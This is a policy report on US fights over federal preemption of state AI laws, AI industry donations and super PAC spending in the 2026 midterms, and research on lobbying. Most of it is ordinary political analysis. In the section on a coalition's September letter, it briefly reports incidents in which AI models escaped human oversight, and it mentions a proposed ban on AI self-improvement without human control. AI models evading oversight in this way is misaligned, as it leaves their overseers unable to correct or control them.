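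Supporters chose this package because the Senate could pass it with a simple majority instead of 60 votes, under a procedure called budget reconciliation. Each provision passed this way must have a real effect on the federal budget, and a plain ban on state laws would probably have failed that test. In June Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. States could keep enforcing their AI laws if they gave up the money. His first version applied the condition to the $42 billion broadband programme. Cruz tied it to a new $500 million fund instead after the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, raised objections. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the new wording still endangered the original programme's funding.

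That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass a moratorium. Andreessen Horowitz and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, also backed one. Supporters said that start-ups couldn't follow fifty sets of rules and that the burden would help China. Anthropic was the main exception among the large developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt for a technology changing so fast, and proposed a federal transparency standard instead.

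The moratorium's opponents had less money but came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress against it, as did 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Child-safety groups and musicians' organisations also opposed it.

Senators who opposed the moratorium gave different reasons. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wanted to protect a Tennessee law against copying a singer's voice with AI. She also said Congress shouldn't stop states from protecting children online before it had passed protections of its own. Josh Hawley argued that a federal system should let states try out different rules. Cantwell and other Democrats argued that the moratorium would favor technology companies at consumers' expense.

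On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's likeness. But a state law would lose its exemption if it put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics warned that companies would use that phrase in court to challenge the laws the compromise was meant to protect. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day and joined Cantwell in moving to strike the whole provision. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

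The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, since even Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Republicans held 53 seats and could lose only three votes if every Democrat opposed them. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, the supporters probably lacked a majority, and senators who favoured the provision had little reason to vote for it when it was going to lose. The companies and the White House had come within a few votes of a moratorium with no federal duties attached, but they failed even though they needed only a simple majority, the most favourable voting rule in the Senate.

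### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again that autumn. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill. On 18 November Trump asked Congress to pass a single federal standard, either in that bill or separately. Unlike the budget package, the defence bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Thirty-six attorneys general objected, as did Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. In early December Scalise conceded that the defence bill wasn't the best place for the measure, and negotiators left it out.

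On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It gave tasks to several parts of the government:

- The Justice Department was to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and to deny those states the broadband money left over after they had paid for building networks.
- Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
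- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission were to look for ways to override state rules under existing statutes.
- Trump's advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress, which would leave states free to legislate on child safety, data centres and their own purchases of AI.

The order could not cancel a state law. Federal law overrides state law when Congress passes a statute or an agency makes a rule under one, but no statute covered frontier AI. The president also cannot freely add conditions to money that Congress has granted. The task force could argue in court that a state law unconstitutionally burdened trade between states, but that argument had recently become harder to win.

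Two Supreme Court cases about pigs show how much a state's power to regulate can depend on whether a federal statute overrides it. In 2023 the court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the affected farms were in other states. No federal statute forbade the ban. In an earlier case, *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs, because Congress had barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) uses the earlier case to show how far an AI preemption law might reach. Without such a law, a state defending its AI rules is closer to California's position in 2023.

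Trump's order put some pressure on states. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, and Colorado soon replaced the law with one that Bullock calls less onerous and friendlier to business. The lawsuit doesn't fully explain the change, because Colorado's politicians had postponed the law and were trying to soften it before Trump signed the order. But states kept passing laws on frontier AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days after the order, and Illinois passed its own law in 2026.

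Supporters of preemption say that state legislatures are too hostile to AI to be left to regulate it. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against this. It found that reports by AI committees in 18 states consistently emphasised AI's benefits over its risks, which they often discussed only briefly. But the committees only advise the legislatures, which pass the laws that companies have to obey.

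### Federal duties in exchange for preemption

The order's most important result was the framework for legislation it had asked Trump's advisers to write, which the White House published on 20 March 2026 with seven priorities. Bloomberg Law's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026) reported that lobbyists who had spent a year courting the administration then turned back to Congress. One of them said the framework had "expanded the scope of engagement".

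Blackburn had circulated her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. In *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, the law firm Manatt judged the draft unlikely to advance as written. However, Manatt expected its provisions on liability, evaluation and the safety of young people to return in narrower bills because they had bipartisan support.

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to Bullock, administration officials who had dismissed such risks then began to discuss licensing. In early June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. With no law designed for restricting such models, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to a related model, Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic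 had to withdraw the model from everyone.

Mythos also helped produce the first serious bipartisan proposal on preemption. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the moratorium, had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, agreed to work with him and cited Mythos as a reason. They released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. Unlike the moratorium, it combined preemption with binding duties.

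| Proposal | What developers would have to do | What would happen to state law |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nothing | States could not enforce AI laws for ten years |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Protect children; no general safety duty for frontier models and no new AI regulator | Congress would override state rules on AI development but keep general laws |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Above $500 million in yearly revenue: publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents, and submit to audits and licensed verifiers | Laws "specifically regulating" model development would lapse for three years; laws on the use of AI would survive |
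| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties in three tiers, with licensed verifiers for the largest developers; the Commerce Secretary could suspend a dangerous model | States could not add duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting |
| Senate draft, reported September 2026 | Design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes; the government could block a release, subject to appeal in court | The bill would override state AI laws, to an extent still under negotiation |

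The June draft was 269 pages long and covered many other subjects, including schools and data on jobs. Bullock considered its safety rules stronger than those of any state. California's SB 53 lets a company comply with a vague safety plan, as he says xAI has done, whereas the draft would have allowed the Commerce Department to set minimum standards. Illinois requires audits but lets developers choose and pay the auditors, and has few rules about who qualifies. The draft would have let a federal office license auditors and revoke their licences.

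Bullock nonetheless concluded that the draft would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause. The draft defined "development" to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model was safe enough to release. A court might therefore strike down any state law that a company could obey only by changing how it trained its models, even if the law was written as a rule about use. He thought the clause would almost certainly override a Texas ban on building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and might override state laws on chatbots for children. It would also have stopped states from passing new laws on development until 2029, a period when he expected the risks to grow.

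The sponsors described the draft's effect differently. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and let state attorneys general help enforce the new rules. The only other California laws it listed as preempted were one on summaries of training data and part of one on marking AI-generated content. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

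Safety groups attacked the clause at once. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants stricter AI rules, said it would turn the minimum set by states into a federal maximum. His group had already begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter of protest. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry groups also opposed the draft, as did civil society and labour groups. Some businesses evidently wanted preemption, but not if it came with these duties.

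Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which dropped most of the draft's other subjects and narrowed its preemption to match the duties it imposed. The change won over several critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode and Bullock had both opposed the draft, but Calvin called the bill "meaningfully better" and Bullock called it the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. That release collected praise, so it doesn't measure general support for the bill. Bullock added that passing such a bill still looked like "a pretty heavy lift".

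The bill also offered companies some protection from actions like the one against Fable 5. Federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe only through the bill's own emergency orders. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a preliminary order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Commerce Secretary made a new finding. Developers could demand a hearing and then go to court. Breaking an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day.

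The bill still had other problems. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which studies how to audit AI, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, because developers might otherwise face neither for a time. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critical post about the bill, warned that the federal version might displace the state laws and then not survive review. The bill had also lost the draft's whistleblower protections. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supported the bill, pointed out that a company with little revenue could spend far more than $10 billion on development and still avoid the top tier, which had the strictest oversight.

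Trahan was revising the proposal in November. By then critics had focused on the under secretary of commerce for AI security, a new official who would run the system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out that the July text established the post in a single line of its definitions section. On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) described the bill as sweeping, but the outline gave committees no legal text to vote on.

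In separate Senate negotiations, John Thune, the majority leader, was working with Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would go further than the House's in one respect, by giving developers a general duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms, which Reuters learned from two Senate aides and two other people close to the talks. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Cruz cancelled a committee markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety, but said in September that the committee might still hold one.

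### Why either side can block a deal

Most Republican leaders and much of the industry will not accept new federal duties unless Congress also overrides state laws. They think a federal law that left state laws in place would only add a fifty-first set of rules. Most Democrats, safety groups and state officials will not give up state laws unless the federal duties are strong enough to replace them. The two camps don't match the parties exactly, since Hawley, Blackburn and many Republican governors have defended the states' powers.

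Both sides can stop a bill. While Republicans controlled Congress, their leaders and committee chairs could keep a bill that lacked preemption from reaching a vote, and Trump could veto it. Democrats could filibuster a bill that paired preemption with weak duties. Budget reconciliation got around the filibuster in 2025, but it is poorly suited to passing safety duties, most of which have little to do with the budget.

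Both sides can also tolerate having no deal, at least for a while. Safety advocates can keep getting state laws passed, which Bullock says has been much easier than passing federal ones. Companies can comply with three broadly similar state laws on frontier AI and have no federal duties. Compliance costs companies more as states pass stricter or less similar laws, so they may concede more in return for preemption later than they would have in 2025. That gives safety advocates a reason to wait, but a serious accident could happen in the meantime under laws they consider too weak.

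Trading state laws for federal regulation is harder because it requires trust. Preemption takes effect on the date set in the law, whereas federal duties depend on officials to write and enforce rules. Bullock was unsure that the Commerce Department would make this a priority, since its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical about AI safety. A Democrat who agreed to the June draft would have given up working state laws for the promise of regulation by the Trump administration. The draft reduced that risk by ending preemption after three years unless Congress renewed it, and by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duties.

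The two sides might be able to reconcile their demands. Bullock thought most of the AI safety community would support a bill, or at least stay neutral, if it replaced only the state rules that had a federal equivalent. The FRONTIER Act came close to this in July. But ARI (2026) and other groups took a harder line in a letter to the Senate on 16 September. They wanted the government to set mandatory safety standards, independent evaluators to test models, and states to keep the right to go beyond federal law. The letter cited incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight. Its signatories included Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Such a federal minimum would give companies almost none of the uniformity they had asked for.

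Disagreement over preemption therefore explains much of the deadlock, but perhaps not all of it. The FRONTIER Act addressed the main objections to the June draft, yet in the bill's first weeks the House took no recorded action on it beyond sending it to committee. Congress was also nearing an election, and in late September *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure it might plausibly pass before then was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. Hawley and Blumenthal spent the same month pressing leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

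Many AI companies repeatedly asked Congress for preemption, with the president's support, and failed to get it, which suggests that they don't simply get what they want from Congress. But their insistence on preemption has made binding duties harder to pass, because a bill that contains duties but not preemption loses Republican votes it might otherwise win. The companies are also divided over which duties they would accept in exchange for preemption, and Anthropic softened its position on preemption within weeks of its draft bill leaking in October.

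### Proposals for an AI committee

Some senators think Congress also needs a better forum for negotiating AI bills. Several committees in each chamber share responsibility for these bills. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico, called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

The idea gained importance after the November elections, when Democrats won both chambers and Senator Chris Van Hollen challenged Chuck Schumer for majority leader. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates asking for a "day-one plan" on AI. His letter suggests a select committee with its own powers and resources, working alongside the existing committees (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement,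 in which AI systems build more capable successors without human control. The next day, the Associated Press reported that Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly in the new Congress (*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint congressional committee. He also promised to advance bipartisan bills that would require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*.

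A new committee could build up expertise and give members of both parties a regular place to bargain. It could approve bills only if Congress gave it that power. If it could only hold hearings and make recommendations, the existing committee chairs would still decide which bills advanced, and some might use its work as a reason to wait. Critics said in 2023 that Schumer's forums were being used to justify delay. Hickok and Rotenberg objected to the forums' private format at the time, and in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) they urged whoever won the leadership contest not to repeat it.

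None of these plans settles how much state law a federal bill should override. In early December 2026 the Senate draft was still under negotiation, and neither chamber had passed the FRONTIER Act, which would lapse with the 119th Congress in January. Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats in the next Congress, by Hickenlooper's count, but ending a filibuster takes 60. Even with Republican help, they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to enact a bill.

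## What have AI companies' political donations achieved?

AI companies and their executives have given money to President Trump's committees and projects. Since August 2025, AI executives and investors have also funded super PACs that spend on congressional elections. Trump adopted several policies that his donors wanted, though he had promised at least one of them before they gave. The AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), and most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost.

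### Gifts to the president

Inaugural committees, which pay for the ceremonies when a president takes office, may accept unlimited donations, including from corporations, but must name their donors. Trump's 2025 committee raised about $239 million, more than double the previous record. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia each gave $1 million, and Sam Altman gave $1 million of his own money. Later that year OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. In October 2025 the White House listed Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the donors to the president's new ballroom. Google's contribution came from the settlement of a lawsuit Trump had brought against YouTube.

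Within a year of the donations, Trump adopted several policies that AI companies liked. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI, agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China and signed an order against state AI laws. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, calls the inaugural fundraising an "open invitation for corporate bribery" and argues that the industry's spending brought clear returns.

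The order of events doesn't prove that the donations led Trump to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had promised to revoke it during the campaign, before these companies gave to his inauguration, and the revocation helped developers that gave nothing just as much. Companies also tend to give to presidents whose policies they already like, and some give to whoever wins. Microsoft gave $500,000 to Trump's inauguration in 2017 and the same to Biden's in 2021.

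Donors also lost some important fights. In April 2025 the government took Meta to trial in a case that could have forced it to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, and kept asking a court to break up Google. That month, NPR reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club where a seat cost $1 million, and that the White House had then shelved its plan to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chip. Within days Nvidia disclosed that the government had imposed the restriction after all.

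Better evidence that donations bought a policy would be a decision that treated donors differently from similar companies that hadn't given, or a sudden reversal that nothing else could explain. Nvidia's H20 export licences of July 2025 come closest, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent months making his case to Trump in person, and the administration then demanded 15 per cent of the revenue.

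### The model borrowed from cryptocurrency

The AI super PACs copied Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies and investors set up for the 2024 elections. Its donors built a very large fund and made sure politicians knew about it. Fairshake then spent heavily against a few opponents and rewarded allies in both parties. According to The Argument, it spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York. All three lost. Fortune (2024) noted that the industry's ads in crucial races avoided mentioning cryptocurrency.

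This kind of spending is meant to influence politicians who are not its targets. In 2024 Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). In July 2025 Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency, and many Democrats voted for it. Fear of Fairshake may have won some of those votes, but Trump also supported the law.

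Fairshake's reputation rested partly on defeats that might have happened anyway. Brown was running in a state that Trump carried by 11 points, and a pro-Israel super PAC spent several times as much as Fairshake against Bowman.

### Who funds the AI super PACs

Leading the Future, the largest AI network, started in August 2025. Its main aim is a single federal framework that would override stricter state rules. Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, is also a spokesman for Fairshake. The network supports Democrats through its Think Big committee and Republicans through American Mission. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the technology critic Molly White, shows that the network raised $80.8 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave $25 million between them.

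Other published totals are much higher. Leading the Future announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That figure may include pledges, or money held by Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. In a legal complaint that May, Campaign Legal Center (2026) put the funding at over $125 million, including $50 million from the two founders and another $50 million from their firm. The tracker treats these as the same money, so the complaint probably counts it twice.

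Meta has concentrated on state elections, for which it had set aside about $65 million by early 2026. It funds super PACs that aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California, and both Meta and Google back another that works on California legislative races (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). Friendlier state legislatures would give the companies some of what they want without a federal law, because states have passed most of the AI laws that companies want Congress to override.

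Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to oppose it. It wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party, led by former Representatives Brad Carson, a Democrat who also heads ARI, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. The nonprofit Public First Action sends money to the network's super PACs and said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

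Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says the nonprofit must spend both gifts on public education and policy, and can't use them to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate. News reports that treat Public First's campaign ads as Anthropic's spending are therefore inaccurate. But the restriction doesn't fully separate the company from the ads, because a nonprofit that receives $40 million for education can put more of its other money into elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the Public First network $1 million.

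Most of Public First's other donors are unknown. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that Anthropic was the only donor the nonprofit had publicly disclosed, though Anthropic had supplied a quarter of the $80 million the group claimed by the end of June. Public First's supporters want AI companies to disclose more, but its own finances are harder to trace than those of Leading the Future's super PACs.

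### Payments through Delaware companies

Campaign Legal Center alleges that Leading the Future's super PACs, which name their donors, conceal whom they pay. In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), it says that Think Big sent 96.8 per cent of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants and American Mission sent 94.4 per cent to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and had no websites. The super PACs reported paying them for expenses as varied as television ads, text messages and banking fees.

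Super PACs must report who receives their money. Campaign Legal Center argues that the two companies merely pass payments on to the real suppliers, whom the super PACs should have named. The payments totalled more than $30 million by late October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept. Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept, but it had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal. The FEC had too few commissioners to act on the complaint, so nobody has ruled on it. If the allegation is true, the missing names would make it harder to check whether the super PACs share consultants with the candidates they support, which could be a sign of illegal coordination.

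### Alex Bores and the primaries

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on one candidate, Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores sought the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat in Manhattan and lost in June.

Bores lost even though most of that money supported him. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, which leaves roughly $13 million from Public First on his side. Including other groups, pro-Bores spending reached $19.2 million, according to Citation Needed's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money*.

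Bores's defeat wasn't much of a victory for Leading the Future either. The winner, Micah Lasher, took 39 per cent of the vote and then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores (Fortune, 2026). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks produced a backlash that lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores said the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue. Both men had an interest in making these claims, but Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result. A person familiar with its strategy said it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way, according to a news article that Encode reposted.

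The networks also opposed each other in Illinois. Think Big spent more than $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman with a fraud conviction, and Public First's Democratic arm spent about $1 million against him. Jackson lost to Donna Miller, a county commissioner (Fortune, 2026). In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, who won a Republican nomination.

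### The November results

AI super PACs spent much less in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data-centre construction. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI rules, commissioned a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, which found that about three-quarters would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC backed that candidate.

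The caution may also come from wanting allies in both parties. A group risks making enemies when it takes sides in a race that could decide which party controls Congress, but in a primary for a safe seat it can help choose the member without offending the other party.

Leading the Future made one large exception in South Carolina, where its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". The table shows this and other races that drew AI money, using figures from Stan and White. Some of the money went to primaries for the same seats.

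| Race | AI money | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from the same group | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary, from Public First | Marques lost |
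| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary, from Public First | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

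### Did the money choose winners?

A super PAC can easily achieve a high win rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of its 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million supported losing candidates.

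White's *Election results* reports that cryptocurrency and AI donors, taken together, got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91 per cent. Measured in dollars, 72 per cent of their money was spent on the winning side. Neither figure shows how many of the winning candidates would have lost without the money.

A poor win-loss record can also be a misleading measure of what the donations achieved. White found that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The losing candidate was a Republican in all nine, and Democrats were winning both chambers of Congress that night. The super PACs would have had a strong record if they had backed the Democrats in those races. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats. Voters also rejected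 data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But Republicans without any AI money lost as well, so the results don't show that the money hurt the candidates who received it.

Cryptocurrency groups spent $40 million against Sherrod Brown in 2024, when he lost his Senate seat, and $64 million to keep him out of the Senate in 2026, when he won. His opponent and the political climate had changed, and the larger sum wasn't enough to overcome those changes.

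The effect of AI money is also hard to separate from that of cryptocurrency money. By the eve of the election, the Republican arms of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network, and Leading the Future, the AI network, had both spent in 15 races, backing the same candidate in each. Crediting the AI network for any wins by those candidates would be guesswork.

Even if the money did win a race, the result might not show much about voters' views on AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Think Big ad that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA". American Mission's ad for Gober called him a "MAGA warrior", and The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the ad never explicitly mentioned AI. Voters who liked these ads weren't endorsing federal preemption, although a winning candidate may still feel grateful to whoever paid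 for them.

### Did it deter legislators?

Companies could benefit more from deterring lawmakers from proposing rules than from helping candidates win elections, but deterrence is harder to observe because a lawmaker who decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no record.

Researchers could test whether Leading the Future frightened legislators by comparing members who faced difficult primaries with members who didn't. If it did, the vulnerable members should have become less willing to sponsor safety bills after August 2025, and the difference between the two groups should have grown after the attack on Bores. It would also be good evidence if sponsors withdrew their names after a threat, or if aides testified that fear of the ads had killed a bill.

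The public evidence so far mostly points the other way, but only weakly. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost, but their bill offered some of the preemption that Leading the Future wanted, so they had less to fear than Bores did. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal kept pressing for their testing bill, but neither senator was up for re-election in 2026. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won a state Senate race after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. His win shows that defying the White House on AI need not end a political career, though White House pressure is not quite the same as opposition from a super PAC.

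Leading the Future also carried out its threat only once. According to the tracker, all of the network's spending against candidates targeted Bores, who wasn't in Congress, whereas Fairshake had made examples of a sitting senator and a sitting representative. Other politicians could reasonably conclude that opposing the AI industry is less dangerous than opposing cryptocurrency was in 2024, though Leading the Future's donors can afford to refill its fund.

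Congress passed no frontier AI law in 2023 or 2024, but AI super PACs can't have deterred it then because they didn't exist yet. At most, they could have contributed to its inaction since August 2025.

Groups that want regulation may also deter legislators. ARI advertised against preemption in Trahan's home state before she and Obernolte narrowed their bill's preemption provision. The ads may have contributed to that change, but so may detailed objections from lawyers and state legislators. As with Trump's donors, the order of events doesn't establish the cause.

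### Did it buy access?

Spending on safe seats makes more sense as a way to gain goodwill than as a way to change who wins. Leading the Future spent about $1.1 million supporting Representative Ritchie Torres and almost $1 million supporting Representative Joseph Morelle, both New York Democrats. A super PAC can't coordinate its ads with a candidate, but the candidate can easily find out who paid for them. Experiments on donors in general suggest that money can help people get meetings, and AI companies' money probably does too. But election filings don't record meetings or link donations to changes in bills.

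In April 2026 Anthropic formed AnthroPAC, a more traditional, employee-funded PAC that can give directly to candidates of both parties (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)). It can legally give each candidate up to $5,000 per election, which is too little to decide a race for Congress but can pay for a place at a fundraiser.

Accepting AI money may now hurt a politician more than it did in 2025. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign backed by more than 50 organisations, asks politicians to pledge to refuse help from Leading the Future. If many candidates come to see the network's support as an embarrassment, they will be less grateful for it.

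The clearest example of access to the White House involves Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI. According to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, he was reportedly there shortly before Trump publicly called for preemption in November 2025, and he oversaw a $10 million advertising campaign for preemption. The visit may have affected the timing or wording of Trump's appeal, but it is unlikely to have changed his position, since the White House had supported the moratorium on state AI laws that spring, before Leading the Future existed. The network's money also did not guarantee it the White House's goodwill. NBC News reported in October 2025 that the White House was irked by the new super PAC, which planned to support Democrats as well as Republicans.

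## What does research on lobbying say about money and inaction?

Most studies find only a weak link between how much a group spends in Washington and whether it gets what it wants. Existing policy usually stays in place, no matter who is spending. But money seems to help more when one side has far more of it, and an effect too small for researchers to detect can still be worth millions to a company. Nearly all of this research covers other industries, and some of it applies to AI better than the rest.

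### The advantage of existing policy

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 issues for four years each. To avoid studying only famous fights, they drew organisations at random from lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. The answers ranged from trade with China to social workers' pay for treating nursing home patients. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002.

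After two years, policy had not changed at all on 68 of the 98 issues, and after four years it still had not changed on 58. By that standard, the lack of a frontier AI law little more than three years after senators first proposed licensing is ordinary, and would be even if AI companies had never lobbied.

The side with more money won about half the time. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52 per cent of the issues the team could compare, and the side that gave more to campaigns did so on 47 per cent. Rich groups often had rich opponents and poor allies. Telephone companies, for example, paid for a campaign against a tax on phone calls and recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to join it, but the tax survived.

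One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 issues. Well-funded defenders of existing policy kept it in six cases out of seven, while well-funded challengers won some change in five out of twelve. Baumgartner and colleagues also estimated each side's chance of success after two years, holding other factors constant:

| Situation | Defenders keep the policy unchanged | Challengers win some change |
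|---|---|---|
| Side is weak in resources compared with its opponents (20th percentile) | 76% | 17% |
| Side is strong in resources (80th percentile) | 94% | 32% |
| White House is not working against the side | 88% | 24% |
| White House is working against the side | 29% | 6% |

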